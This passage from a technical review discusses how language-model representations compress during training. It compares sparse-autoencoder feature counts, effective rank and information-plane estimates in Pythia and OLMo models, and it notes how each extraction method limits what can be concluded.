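In the smaller model, removing the 32 persistent features with fairly confident labels, such as discourse markers and word endings, raised the error by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text, raised it by 0.91 nats. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55, but the pattern suggests that the features that are easiest to name can be a poor guide to what a network relies on.

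Stecher and colleagues conclude that by the end of training, the persistent features had organised 64% of all active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one. They link a broad feature to a narrower one if the narrower feature is active mostly on tokens where the broad one is also active, and if the overlap is greater than chance would explain. A feature counts as organised if a chain of these links connects it to a persistent feature. Because the links measure only overlap, they do not show that one feature developed out of another.

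The 64% is also due in large part to features disappearing. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share rose from 45% to 62%, but the number of organised features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. The total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly because the autoencoder for the last layer stopped finding them.

### Effective dimensions through training

Other researchers measure compression without extracting features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use effective rank, a count of the directions in which activations vary:

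effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. If two directions have half the variance each, the effective rank is 2. If one of four directions has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, even though the activations vary in all four.

In OLMo and Pythia models of many sizes, the effective rank of the last layer's activations at the final token of each text changed in three phases. It fell sharply at the start, while the learning rate was being raised, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later fell again. As the rank grew, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Accuracy on factual questions improved mainly during the second fall. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of a further rise and fall after that.

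Even in the last phase, OLMo-2 7B used many directions with little variance to answer questions. On SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, it was 97.0% accurate. Removing the ten directions with the most variance lowered its accuracy only to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%, and keeping 50 lowered it to 30.8%.

Two later studies found similar phases. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), a related measure for Pythia-1.4B drops sharply, recovers and falls again late in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) also describes expansion followed by compression. It finds that models trained on formal logic before ordinary text end up with a lower effective rank, so the degree of late compression depends partly on what a model learned first.

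### Information estimates for OLMo2

*Learning is Forgetting* comes closer to the original theory by placing language models on an information plane. Conklin and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1 and compare it with a set of random directions. Each vector is shared out among these directions, with the largest shares going to the nearest ones. The average shares form a distribution with an entropy H(Z), where Z stands for the activations. The information about the input is then

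I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | X = x)

In the simplest version, X is the current token and Y is the next one. Other versions include up to three earlier tokens in X and extend Y in the same way. Longer contexts occur too rarely to count.

The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights first gained information about the output and then lost information about the input, as the theory predicts. The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from the ideal trade-off. By contrast, Li and colleagues found a late fall in effective rank even in models with fewer than a billion weights. The two measures cover different layers and tokens, so both results could be correct.

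Sharing each vector among nearby directions blurs the activations, much as binning did in the dispute over small networks. Conklin and colleagues state that they do not estimate the true entropy, only a value useful for comparisons on the same text. When X and Y included more context, the 7-billion-parameter model also lost information about the output. Under the original theory, good compression would not lose this information.

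X here is also much less than the whole input. A layer that loses information about the current token may be gaining information about the words before it, just as Saxe and colleagues' linear networks could lose information about one part of the input while gaining it about another. Among 47 finished models, those with less information about the current token tended to do better on benchmarks (a correlation of −0.38), as did those in which context made up a larger share of the information.

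### Compression and named features in the same model

Token identity is a human-defined feature, so *Learning is Forgetting* does connect a compression measure to such a feature during training. But it examines what the layers encode rather than what the predictions depend on, and it does not cover grammar.

Other studies partly link linguistic features to compression during training. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) tracks linguistic compositionality and intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables needed to describe the activations. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of trained models, at about the depth where probes for syntax and meaning start to work. Untrained models have no such peak, so in these models training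 expands the representation where linguistic features become readable. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) links intrinsic dimension to parts of speech, but it compares layers of finished models rather than stages of training.

Stecher and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they report both effective rank and the number of active extracted features. The table shows their values for Pythia-160M.

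| Layer | Effective rank, step 10,000 | Effective rank, step 143,000 | Active features, step 10,000 | Active features, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 378 | 205 | 851 | 908 |
| 5 | 220 | 55 | 963 | 790 |
| 8 | 276 | 78 | 954 | 673 |
| 11 | 191 | 13 | 838 | 37 |

In layer 2, the effective rank fell by almost half while the number of active features rose slightly. In layer 5, the effective rank fell by three quarters and the number of active features by less than a fifth. A network can therefore have many distinct features while most of its variance lies in few directions.

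None of these studies measures both compression and the use of named linguistic features in the same training run. Public checkpoints would make this possible. At each checkpoint, researchers could change a subject's number or a verb's tense, record how the model's predictions change, and compute effective rank on the same sentences.

### What depends on the extraction method

The autoencoder failed on layer 11, which is why the table appears to show extreme concentration there. Its 37 remaining features were active on every token, and replacing the layer's activations with its reconstruction harmed the language model more than replacing them with their average. The language model itself kept improving on new text. Training the autoencoder on ten times as many tokens still left only 38 features. Low effective rank alone was not enough to cause the failure, because the autoencoder for a layer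 of the larger model worked even though that layer's effective rank was only 6.

The design of an extraction method can also hide some changes during training. Stecher and colleagues' autoencoders allow exactly 32 features to be active for each token at every checkpoint, so they could not detect a fall in the number of features per token. A crosscoder gives all checkpoints the same feature activations, which makes it hard to see when a feature changes what it responds to. The old and new versions may appear as two separate features, one fading and one emerging.

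Xu and colleagues started each autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, which makes features easy to follow but biases the results towards continuity. They report finding features similar to those from ordinary training. Autoencoders trained separately can divide the same activations differently, so some features that seem to appear or disappear may be artefacts of the extraction method. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds, the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, which suggests that the size of the group is reliable but does not show that it contained the same features each time.

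Ge and colleagues attribute the lower total dimensionality in their larger model to its smaller dictionary, which has 32,768 features compared with the smaller model's 98,304. A count of extracted features therefore also depends on the size of the dictionary, just as the relative feature usage that Penzel and colleagues computed depends on their list of twelve features.
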